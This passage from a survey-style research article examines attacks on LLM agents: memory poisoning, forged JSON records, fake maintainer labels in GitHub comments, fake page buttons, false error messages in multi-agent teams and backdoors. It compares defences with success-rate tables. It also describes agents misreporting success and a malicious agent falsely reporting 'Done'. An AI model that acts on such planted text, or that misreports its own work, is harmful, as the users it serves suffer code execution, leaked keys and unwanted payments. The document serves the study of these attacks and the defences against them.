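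Here someone else wrote the agent's supposed reply, and the agent had never agreed to anything. The stored text is therefore closer to an inserted plan than to one of MINJA's records. The attack worked because neither the platform nor the model checked who had written each line.

To measure such attacks, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks such as placing trades and voting on proposals. They tested the same core attack text in two places. For prompt injection, the text appeared in the output of a tool, inside an urgent message that named the user and the model. For memory injection, it appeared under a neutral heading as a summary of the agent's past plans and actions. Memory injection succeeded more often on all four models. On the strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, prompt injection almost never worked, but memory injection worked 55.1% of the time.

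This comparison is close to the control missing from the Agent-E experiments, because the same order appears once as outside text and once as part of the agent's history. It supports the idea that agents trust what they take to be their own history. But the wording around the order also changed, and a model trained to distrust urgent messages might reject one version for its tone alone. A cleaner test would use the neutral wording in both places.

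### Poisoned pages, emails and single messages

Two studies from 2026 describe attacks that need neither a shared memory nor any conversation with the attacker. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) describes web pages that poison an agent's memory when the agent views them. In its example, a seller hides an instruction in a product page for game-controller skins. The user's agent views the page while shopping and saves a record of the visit. Days later, the user asks the agent to research games on Reddit. The software retrieves the shopping record as relevant, and the agent posts a favourable review of the seller's product.

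The delay helps the attacker get around some permission systems. A system that confines an agent to the website its task requires would stop a shopping agent from posting on Reddit. But by the time the planted instruction takes effect, the user has sent the agent to Reddit for another reason.

Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks on simulated websites. The attack succeeded most often on GPT-5-mini (32.5%), followed by GPT-5.2 (23.4%) and GPT-OSS-120B (19.5%). The GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 figures come from tests in which the researchers made the websites malfunction by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing every scroll and scrambling everything the agent typed. Without these faults, the same planted instruction succeeded 3.6% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 6.4% on GPT-5.2.

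The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that "frustrated" agents are more susceptible to attack, because the planted instruction told the agent to act only if it was having trouble, for example with clicks that did not respond. The faults made that condition true. Runs with faults also had a higher step limit, 37 instead of 15, which gave the agent more opportunities to follow the instruction. On GPT-5.2, a different text, written as an urgent system message, succeeded 22.3% of the time without faults, almost as often as the best attack with them.

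This attack relies less on imitation than MINJA does. The stored record contains an instruction from a web page, and the agent obeys it later, so the attack is essentially a delayed prompt injection.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in February, instead plants false statements about the user in emails, code comments and product descriptions. The agent then stores these statements as the user's preferences. In one example, the poisoned memories suggest that the user routinely automates uploads and keeps private files separate from files meant for publication. When the user later asks the agent to post every line of a file on social media, the agent does so without checking, and one of the lines is a social security number.

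| Model | Instructions hidden in tool results | Poisoned memory | Poisoned memory, request repeated | Poisoned memory, detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 67.3% | 43.2% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 93.1% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 86.6% | 34.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% |

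(All figures are attack success rates. The last two columns show the effect of a defence.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a task hidden in tool results, even when the attacker spread it over several steps, but poisoned memories succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more vulnerable through memory than through tool results, while the two open models and GPT-4o were less vulnerable through memory. This fits the CrAIBench results. Developers have apparently trained newer models to refuse instructions from third parties, which helps less when the attacker's text looks like stored information about the user.

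*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a single message can be enough to poison an agent's memory. The first part of the message is a passage full of common words on a topic such as health, so that the software will retrieve the stored message when anyone asks about that topic. The second part is a short string, optimised using the model's gradients to force a fixed answer wherever it appears in a long prompt.

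The paper's headline success rate of 76.6% applies only to cases in which the software had already retrieved the poisoned record. Three things have to go right for an attack on memory:

*P*(success) = *P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved | stored) × *P*(followed | retrieved)

The main test used the memory system MemoryOS with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. MemoryOS always stored the message but retrieved it for only 46.5% of relevant queries. The attack succeeded in 76.6% of those cases, so its overall success rate was 35.6%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%. Retrieval became rarer as the memory filled up, averaging 61.4% on the first relevant query after the attack and 35.4% over the first fifty.

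The attacker also needs the weights of the agent's model or a closely related model. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 3- and 14-billion versions, but one optimised jointly on the 7-billion model and a smaller one worked on them in 36.8% and 64.2% of cases, respectively, once it was retrieved. For agents built on closed models, InjecMEM is therefore a less immediate threat than MINJA, which uses only plain language.

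Success rates from different studies aren't comparable because they cover different factors in the formula. MINJA's 76.8% covers retrieval and imitation, but in a small memory. Zou and colleagues and the CrAIBench experiments put the poisoned record straight into the agent's context, so they measured only imitation. Their rates would be lower in an agent that had to store and retrieve the record first.

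Researchers carried out all these attacks on memory as demonstrations. The ElizaOS payment took place on a test network, where the currency has no real value. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues also mention an earlier demonstration in which outside text created and deleted memories in ChatGPT. These demonstrations show that memory poisoning is possible, but not how often criminals or unscrupulous sellers attempt it.

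### Filters and retraining

Most filters for prompt injection look for instructions, and a poisoned memory may contain none. In AgentLAB's tests on Gemini 3 Flash, a detector of this kind reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in tool results from 43.1% to 13.8%, but that of poisoned memories only from 67.3% to 55.1%. Repeating the user's request at every step worked better than the detector against poisoned memories on five of the six models. On CrAIBench, the best of three detectors that Patlan and colleagues tried missed about half of the malicious memories.

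A filter can do better if its designer knows the attack. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag queries suggesting that one patient's data was stored under another's name. It caught 261 of the 270 MINJA queries sent to the medical agent, but none of the 225 sent to the shopping and question-answering agents. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the medical queries and 82 of the others. But it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients, which would make the agent almost unusable in a hospital.

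Retraining the model gave the largest improvement. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 2,200 tasks with poisoned memories and 3,000 ordinary ones, each with a short piece of sound reasoning written by GPT-4o. The success rate of memory injection fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks. Without the reasoning in the training examples, the rate fell only to about 8.3%. A model's tendency to imitate reasoning, which makes poisoned examples dangerous, can therefore also be used to protect it. The test covered only 31 simple tasks with attacks similar to those in training, so it is unclear how the model would handle a new kind of poisoned memory.

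Some protections don't depend on the model's judgement. Separate memories for each user would block MINJA unless the attacker took over an account, but they wouldn't stop a poisoned web page. Allowing payments only to approved accounts would have prevented the redirected ElizaOS payment, whatever the memory contained, but users often need to pay someone new.

### Checking thoughts against actions

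*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ReAgent, a defence that looks for contradictions in an agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent's own model checks whether the action matches the thought before it. When the task is finished, the model infers the request from the thoughts alone and compares it with the user's actual request.

Suppose a user asks for all the lines containing "error" in a log file, and a backdoor makes the agent delete files as well. If the agent thinks only about searching but issues a command to delete, the first check should catch it. An attacker could avoid that check by making the agent think about deleting too, but then the reconstructed request will include a deletion the user never asked for, which the second check should catch.

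The researchers tested ReAgent on backdoored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It missed 2–33% of attacks on database tasks, 24–47% on operating-system tasks and 10–48% on shopping tasks. Each of the other defences they tried missed at least 88% of attacks on the database tasks. ReAgent wrongly flagged 3–10% of harmless runs on database and operating-system tasks and 12–24% on shopping tasks.

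The comparison with the user's request happens only after the agent has finished. If the backdoor deletes files, the check may not detect it until they are gone. A developer could run the check before each irreversible action, but the model would then have to judge an incomplete set of thoughts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles to detect a harmful action that fits the request. For example, an agent that always buys Adidas still buys the sneakers its user wanted. They did not test it on the Thought-Attack, which would probably be even harder to detect. In that attack, the agent thinks about using Translate_v3 and then uses it, while its thoughts still describe the translation the user asked for.

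Their tests didn't include MINJA either. The medical agent first reasons that patient A's data is saved under patient B and then searches for B, so its thought and action agree. The reconstructed request might mention B and raise an alarm, or the model might accept the bridging step as a good reason for switching from A to B. The agent's reasoning can't settle whether A's data really is stored under B, so someone has to check the hospital's records.

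## Valid reasoning from forged facts

The medical agent in the MINJA attack would have been right to search patient B's record if patient A's data really had moved there. Attackers can also plant a false fact without poisoning a memory or giving the agent any instructions. The agent then still pursues its user's goal and reasons correctly, but from a premise the attacker supplied.

Choi and colleagues studied one form of this, which they call agent data injection. The attacker disguises text as something the software itself recorded, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the result of an earlier tool call.

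### Instructions and trusted data

Choi and colleagues' approximate equalities show how this differs from ordinary prompt injection. As before, *M* is the model and δ the attacker's text. *I* stands for the instructions, *T* for trusted data and *U* for untrusted data, where the attacker can write. In ordinary injection, the model responds almost as if δ were one of its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ δ) ≈ *M*(*I* ⊕ δ, *T*, *U*)

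In agent data injection, the model responds almost as if δ were trusted data:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ δ) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* ⊕ δ, *U*)

The left sides are the same, so the attacker needs no extra access, and a product review or an email is enough for either attack. But a model that treats δ as an instruction abandons the user's task, while one that treats it as trusted data continues the task with an important fact wrong. Many defences look for injected instructions or for actions that depart from the user's request, and an attack that forges facts may involve neither.

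### Why inexact punctuation works

Tools often return data in JSON, a text format that separates fields with delimiters such as quotation marks, colons and braces. An email in this format has separate fields for the sender and the body. Suppose an attacker writes an email whose body contains what looks like a second email from someone else.

An ordinary program would find only one email, with a strange body. The mail tool puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, and the program's parser, the part that reads structured data, follows an exact rule that treats such a mark as just another character. A language model doesn't apply that rule strictly. It interprets the text by how likely each reading seems, so the forged text still looks like a second email to it, even though the punctuation is slightly wrong.

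A forged record can succeed even when its punctuation is very wrong. On GPT-5.2, the forgery succeeded 41.8% of the time with backslashes before the quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. It mattered more whether the fake record was complete. Across six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases and fragments in only 11.8% to 20.0%. Websites and databases have long prevented similar attacks by neutralising a few exact characters, but that can't stop a forgery that works with almost any character.

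| Model | Forged JSON records | Forged web page elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |

(All figures are attack success rates without added defences.)

In these tests, the researchers asked a model a simple question about some data, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's answer. The success rates therefore measure misreading, not harmful actions. The web page results are also weaker evidence about inexact delimiters, because web agents don't alter the characters in a page and the attacker could use the real delimiters. With inexact delimiters, success on GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%. All the web rates are multiples of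 1/15, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model.

### A comment that seems to come from the maintainer

The clearest example involves a coding agent and GitHub, where developers share code and discuss problems with it. Anyone can comment on a public project, so a careful developer might tell the agent to accept advice only from the maintainer, the person responsible for the project.

1. The developer runs into an error that people have discussed on the project's page, and asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix.
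2. The attacker has already posted a comment there. Part of it imitates the start of a new comment, with another person's name and a maintainer label, and recommends installing a certain software package.
3. The agent fetches the discussion. GitHub's data correctly names the attacker as the author of the whole comment, but the model reads it as two comments by different people.
4. The agent reasons that the user wants the maintainer's fix, that the maintainer recommends this package, and that it should therefore install the package.
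5. The agent asks for approval and runs the command, which executes the attacker's code on the developer's computer.

The agent makes its only mistake in step 3. If the maintainer had written the comment, step 4 would be exactly what the user wanted. Choi and colleagues found that the agents generally refused commands from unknown commenters, so the attack depends on the forged label.

They demonstrated the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and then got the same three agents to accept a forged record of their own work. In the second attack, the user asks the agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change includes a fake tool call that appears to fetch the new code, followed by a fake result showing a harmless edit. The agent concludes that it has already examined the code and merges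 the malicious change without looking at it.

This second attack resembles forged reasoning because the model mistakes a stranger's text for part of its own history, but here it is wrong about what it has done rather than what it has decided. The attack is also harder to prepare. An attacker can see how GitHub comments are formatted, but the researchers had to trick the models into revealing the markers around tool calls, which may not always work.

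### Why user approval failed

By default, all three coding agents ask for the user's approval before they run a command. In the maintainer example, Claude Code's approval request showed the command and explained that it would install the package "as suggested by maintainer", which was exactly what the developer had asked for. The model wrote the explanation after misreading the comment, so the user saw a plausible reason for the action and no sign of the forgery.

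The approval request failed differently in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent receives a simplified version of each page in which every button has a number. An attacker posted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real purchase button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and ordered the product instead. Its approval request showed only that Claude wanted to click on the site, not which button or why.

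A fuller explanation might have prevented the purchase, especially if the software had taken the button's name from the page itself. For the coding agent, more explanation from the model would only have made the false story more convincing. The user needed a fact that hadn't passed through the model, such as the commenter's name in GitHub's data. Users can look this up, but Choi and colleagues point out that a developer who rechecks every pull request gains little from automated review. They reasonably predict that users would probably approve the requests, but they did not test this on real users.

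### Affected products and the vendors' responses

The button attack also worked on Google's Antigravity and on Nanobrowser, an open-source web agent. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. In other demonstrations, ChatGPT and Claude attributed an email to the wrong sender, and Claude Code wrongly attributed a Slack message to the channel's administrator. These demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable, but the researchers did not measure how often each attack succeeds on them.

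Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when Choi and colleagues published their paper. The paper doesn't mention any fixes. In a later summary, *Agent Data Injection*, Choi wrote that the purchase attack on Claude in Chrome still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a related attack on Gemini CLI Action, which runs Gemini on GitHub discussions. A researcher added a fake "trusted content" section to a discussion, and the agent published its own access key in a comment. According to the headline, the companies paid for such reports but did not publicise the flaws, so users may not hear about such problems from the vendors.

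### Defences and what they cost

Choi and colleagues also tested complete agents running on GPT-5.2. They added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo, which simulates email, banking, travel and chat tasks. An attack could succeed by changing either what the agent did or what it told the user.

| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
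| None added | – | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | looks for injected instructions | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck | a second model compares actions with the request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | plans first, then carries out the plan | 40.7% | – |
| Randomisation | adds a random code to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, no policies | a model without tools reads untrusted data | 25.0% | – |
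| CaMeL, normal | also tracks where data came from | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | blocks actions that break set rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | also tracks indirect influence | 0% | 36.5% |

(A dash in the last column marks a rate that the paper shows only in a chart.)

The benchmark's 935 ordinary injection attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on the same agents. The added defences explain little of this low rate, because ordinary injection succeeded only 0.2% of the time without them. GPT-5.2 had apparently learned to ignore this kind of attack. But Edelman and colleagues' attacks on Opus 5 show that ordinary injection is not a solved problem.

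Prompt Guard 2 didn't detect any of the 108 forgeries, which contain nothing that looks like an order. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of them. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason only once, so a person relying on its explanation would usually have looked for the wrong problem. AlignmentCheck failed much as the approval requests did. It checks whether the action suits the user's request, and the forgeries lead to actions that do.

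Setting the plan in advance helps little, for the same reason. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows the user's intended steps exactly but sends a payment to a bank account the attacker chose.

Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack. It records which data influenced which values and blocks actions that rely on untrusted data in ways its policies forbid. But with it, the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, which few users would accept. The normal version should have done better than 23.1%, but a programming error made it lose track of the source when a model extracted values from untrusted text.

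Randomisation is probably the best compromise. The software adds an unpredictable code to each genuine field name and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. In the simpler tests on JSON data, this reduced attack success to 3% or less. It lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on the Claude models and hardly at all on the others. In the agent tests, the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history that the agent had to total. The model never needed to look up a particular field, and it counted the fake item with the rest.

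Random identifiers for web page buttons stopped every attack unless the attacker guessed the right identifier. Attacks with a correct guess succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. On Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded 73.3% of the time, more than twice the rate when the identifiers were ordinary numbers.

The researchers also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. This prevented most attacks but damaged web addresses and file names that the model needed. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72% for JSON data, and from 98–100% to 67–81% for web pages.

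### False rules for judging an email

An attacker can also supply a false standard for the agent to apply. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, attacked models that had to decide whether an email was spam, a comment was toxic or a film review was negative. In one example, a spam email includes a notice that only messages with active links now count as spam. The email has no links, so the model lets it through. The notice contains no instruction to ignore the task or call the email safe.

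The researchers automated these attacks by having another model list typical reasons for calling an email spam and choose some that didn't apply to the target email. The model then wrote a passage in which it presented these reasons as the official rules, checked the email against them and concluded that the email wasn't spam.

The attack reversed 93.7% to 96.1% of the verdicts Gemma 3 27B had originally got right, whether or not the prompt included a defence. The success rate of one ordinary injection attack on the toxic-comment task fell from 98.7% to 4.7% when the prompt warned the model about injected instructions.

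The attacked model did keep to its task. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in a particular format, Gemma followed it 98% of the time under their attack and at most 49% under ordinary injection.

Training models to separate instructions from data gave uneven protection. Against models trained with StruQ, the attack still succeeded in 47% to 59% of cases, depending on the task. Against those trained with SecAlign, it succeeded in 55% of cases on spam but only 23% on reviews and 15% on toxic comments.

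These results don't all come from valid reasoning about a false rule. The attacker's passage contains the wrong verdict as well as the rule, so the model may simply copy the verdict, as it might with a forged thought. Liu and colleagues also tested the false rules without the accompanying reasoning, and the attack succeeded 33% to 67% of the time across two models, three tasks and several prompts. These rates are still high, and they better estimate the effect of a false premise alone. However, the tests covered only single verdicts, not agents carrying out longer tasks.

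The researchers could still detect the attack from the model's attention, which shifted away from the original instruction. A similar shift was the best warning sign in Gupta and Tembey's experiments. A filter on attention may therefore catch some attacks that a filter for suspicious instructions misses.

### The inverted query and the wrong passkey

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a single program to call all the tools they need. They gave an agent access to a database showing which users could open which doors, and asked it for everyone who could open door C. The agent wrote a query for every door except C, returned the wrong people and reported that it had succeeded.

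The agent reversed the user's condition because the attacker had planted a file among the tool descriptions telling it to. No fact about the database could have made the reversed query a correct answer to the question. This is therefore a case of ordinary instruction injection, even though the result could pass for the model's own elementary error of logic.

Another of their experiments is a cleaner case of a forged fact. The user asked which doors Emma could open. The agent looked up Emma's passkey with a tool that the attacker controlled, and the tool returned John's. The agent then looked up which doors that passkey opened and reported John's access as Emma's. Its program was correct, and so was every step it took after receiving the passkey.

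Felendler and colleagues list this attack as a danger only for agents that write programs, but an agent that calls its tools one at a time would presumably pass on the wrong passkey too. They report that their defences blocked all the attacks they demonstrated. They assign this attack to a check of the program before it runs, but also say that the program appears correct on inspection, so it is unclear how the defences caught it. They tested the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but give no success rates.

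### Is the reasoning itself corrupted?

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The agents that installed the package and looked up John's doors reasoned validly from false premises, so their arguments were unsound. Both are cases of plan corruption, but calling the chain of reasoning corrupted could wrongly suggest that checking whether each step follows from the last would reveal the fault.

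One way to tell a forged fact from an injected instruction is to ask whether the agent's action would serve the user if the attacker's statement were true. Installing the package and searching with the passkey would, but reversing the query would not. The false spam rule also passes this test, since the model's verdict would be right if the user had set the rule. The model's inference was valid, but it had little reason to accept a definition of spam from the email it was judging.

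The two forged facts also need different fixes. GitHub's data listed the right author, so a model that read it more carefully could have avoided the mistake. The passkey tool's answer was false, so even a model that read it carefully would have needed another source to find that out.

Both plans are induced, so the ownership claim doesn't explain them. The forged pull request review comes closest to supporting that claim, because in that case the agent was wrong about its own past actions.

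Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, ran into the same classification problem with an exploit he had described as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had not followed any malicious instruction. Willison agreed and suggested "confused environment attack" as a better name. That name fits the false passkey but not the maintainer's comment, where the model was confused even though the environment correctly identified the author.

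## A malicious agent that rewrites a team's plan

Felendler and colleagues' agent got the wrong passkey from a tool, but in a team of agents, a false answer can also come from another agent. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and tells the others what to do. The orchestrator changes the plan when an agent reports a problem, so a false report can lead it to add a harmful step. It then gives that step to another agent as an ordinary instruction.

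### How an orchestrator plans and replans

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of AI agents developed at Microsoft. An orchestrator directs four other agents. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

The orchestrator first lists the facts it has, the facts it still needs and some educated guesses. Then it reads a description of each agent and writes a plan that assigns every step to one of them. After each step it answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get.

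A counter goes up whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter passes a limit, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, rewrites the plan and clears the other agents' contexts. The team then starts on the new plan.

The orchestrator can't open a web page or a file itself. Fourney and colleagues compare the way it works with the browser agent to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but relies on the caller to do it and describe the result. If the orchestrator ignored what the other agents reported, it could not recover from a broken link or a missing file.

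### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, turned this reliance on reports into an attack. They call it control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agents act and in what order. The simplest version works like this:

1. The user asks the team to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment. The attacker wrote the file.
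2. The orchestrator tells the file agent to read it.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to see its contents. The file agent passes this on.
4. The orchestrator treats the message as a real failure and adds a subtask to run the file.
5. The code agent gets this instruction from the orchestrator and runs the file. The program opens a connection through which the attacker can control the user's machine.

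The harmful subtask in this example is an induced plan. No agent is malicious, and the code agent is right about who gave it the order.

The researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams. They ran AutoGen with the Magentic-One orchestrator, with a simpler one called Selector, and with no orchestrator, in which case the agents took turns in a fixed order. In the main test, a web page led the team to download a malicious file and open or run it.

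| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | not tested |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

(The middle columns give the success rate of the false error message on each model. Crew AI did not work with the Gemini models.)

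The paper's summary gives average success rates of 45% to 64%. The rates for AutoGen in the table average 67% to 77%, but the summary's averages for AutoGen match the paper's rates for malicious local files, so the two sets of results seem to have been swapped somewhere. Either way, the attack worked far more often than ordinary prompt injection.

Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to the route the request takes. The attacker's text reaches the orchestrator as a status report from a trusted agent, and the orchestrator turns it into an instruction of its own. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without permission tricks it into using its own permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that the user has allowed only to read and summarise invoices. One message asks for a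 payment, and the orchestrator forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that limit. The payment service receives valid credentials and makes the payment.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack did at least as well on average when AutoGen's agents took turns and no orchestrator issued instructions. In every design the agents could see part of each other's history, so the code agent may have read the false error directly. The pretext probably matters too, because the ordinary injections were instructions unrelated to the user's request, while the false error offered a way to complete that request, much like the chained steps that worked on Agent-E.

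One agent's refusal did not always protect the team. GPT-4o never opened such a connection when the user asked directly, but teams running on it did so in most runs of the web attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product, has a similar weakness. A researcher at the security company AppOmni got one of its seemingly harmless agents to recruit more powerful agents for a malicious task. According to The Hacker News (2025), these agents normally act with the permissions of the user who started the task, even if someone with fewer permissions planted the malicious text. ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, but updated its documentation to describe the risk.

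### ControlValve

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov later helped to develop a defence called ControlValve. Before the team starts work, a language model reads the task and writes a graph of which agents may call which others, and in what order, along with a set of plain-language rules for each permitted call. During the task, ordinary code checks every call against the graph, and a language model then checks whether the call follows the rules.

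If the orchestrator tried to run a file because of a false error, the graph might block the code agent from acting at that point, or a rule might forbid running files from outside. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the protection depends on how well these restrictions are written. If the model writes them too loosely, the vulnerability remains for the rest of the task.

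Strict restrictions cause a different problem, because the team may discover during the task that it needs an agent nobody expected. A developer could have ControlValve allow for every possible failure, but then it would permit almost anything. The developer could also have it write new restrictions after each failure, based on what the agents reported, but then a malicious report could influence those restrictions. Plans fixed in advance for a single agent involve a similar trade-off.

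### How Kaer handles a failure

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a team to replan without the orchestrator's planner reading what a failed agent has written. They assume a stronger attacker than Triedman and colleagues did, one who controls an agent in the team and can make it return anything.

In their example, a malicious coding agent in a system with free-text failure reports says that its subtask failed and that the team should run a certain script to fix the problem. The planner adds this step, and the script sends the user's access keys to an outside address. In Kaer, the agent can only choose a reason for the failure from a fixed list. The planner learns that the agent lacks some data and decides for itself where to get it.

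The list has 13 reasons, including a temporary fault in a tool, a missing input, an ambiguous instruction and information that the agent could not find. An agent can report any of them except a failure to respond, which the system records itself. The agent can also write a fuller progress report, but only that agent sees it, and only if it tries the subtask again.

The planner may respond only with a fixed set of seven repairs:

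- run the subtask again
- rewrite its instruction
- change the capabilities it may use, such as web access
- give it to another agent
- add a subtask
- remove a subtask
- change which earlier results a subtask receives

These repairs can't alter completed work, but a long enough series of them could still produce almost any plan for the remaining steps. Kaer therefore checks every new plan before running it. Suppose the plan gives subtask *j* to agent *A*ⱼ with capabilities *C*ⱼ. If *O*(*A*) is the set of capabilities an agent offers, *T* the set the user has allowed for the task, and *R*(*A*) the set of agents that may receive its output, a valid plan requires

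*C*ⱼ ⊆ *O*(*A*ⱼ) and *C*ⱼ ⊆ *T*

for every subtask, and

*A*ⱼ ∈ *R*(*A*ᵢ)

whenever subtask *j* uses the result of subtask *i*. Every result except the last must also serve some later subtask. A repair that needs a capability outside *T* has to wait for the user's approval. While a subtask is running, a separate program called the gateway blocks any tool that the plan has not granted to it.

In the example, these checks might not have stopped the malicious script if the task already allowed an agent to run code and use the internet. But the fixed list of reasons keeps the coder's suggestion from reaching the planner.

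### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues found no existing benchmark that combined attacks with tasks that need replanning, so they built one called Cintra. It has 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the team discovers only while working. In one, the user wants a quarterly revenue figure that appears only on a web page for investors. In another, a shop's website limits how many prices the team can fetch at a time.

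The benchmark also has 14 goals for an attacker, such as ending the task early, locking a database or running a script that encrypts the user's files. The malicious agent is always the one that reads files, because every task uses that agent. The researchers made 164 combinations of goals and tasks and ran each one five times, for 820 attacks on each system and model. They also ran each task five times without an attack.

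| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| ControlValve without the rules | 42.2% / 75.7% | 59.1% / 68.6% | 60.2% / 55.7% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

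(Each cell gives the share of attacks blocked, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.)

The best evidence for Kaer's design is the comparison with its free-text version, which differs only in what the planner reads after a failure. Free text raised the number of successful attacks from 63 to 199 on Sol and from 98 to 194 on Terra.

Kaer's lead over ControlValve is less general. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, only slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Kaer (165) than against ControlValve (175), and Kaer completed fewer tasks. The tasks also suit Kaer, since they all require the kind of replanning that Kaer allows and ControlValve restricts. A benchmark with more predictable tasks might show a smaller gap in completion rates on the GPT models, or none.

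Magentic-One completed the most tasks because its orchestrator reads everything the agents write. On both GPT models, Kaer solved the same eight of the 14 tasks and rarely solved the other six. Most of those six depend on something an agent discovers, such as where a file is. Using the reasons on the list, an agent can report to the planner that information is missing, but not what it found while looking for it.

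The results on Sol also depended heavily on what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Kaer | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End the task early | 0% | 59% | 70% |
| Have a needed agent left out | 0% | 80% | 54% |
| Run a script that encrypts files | 6% | 0% | 84% |
| Lock the database | 20% | 5% | 90% |
| Move a subtask to a chosen agent | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| Skip the work unnoticed | 34% | 17% | 0% |

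(All figures are attack success rates.)

ControlValve checks the instructions that the orchestrator issues, so it stops harmful scripts well but tends to miss steps that the orchestrator leaves out. When the malicious agent did nothing and reported "Done", Kaer accepted the report and moved on. On Sol, Magentic-One's orchestrator always noticed that the same reply was empty.

Some of the failures Kaer records are less serious than they look. If an agent falsely claims to lack a capability, the planner may give its subtask to another agent. If that is the agent the attacker wanted, the benchmark counts the attack as a success, even though the planner never saw the attacker's request and may have made a sensible choice.

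### Two baselines for Kaer

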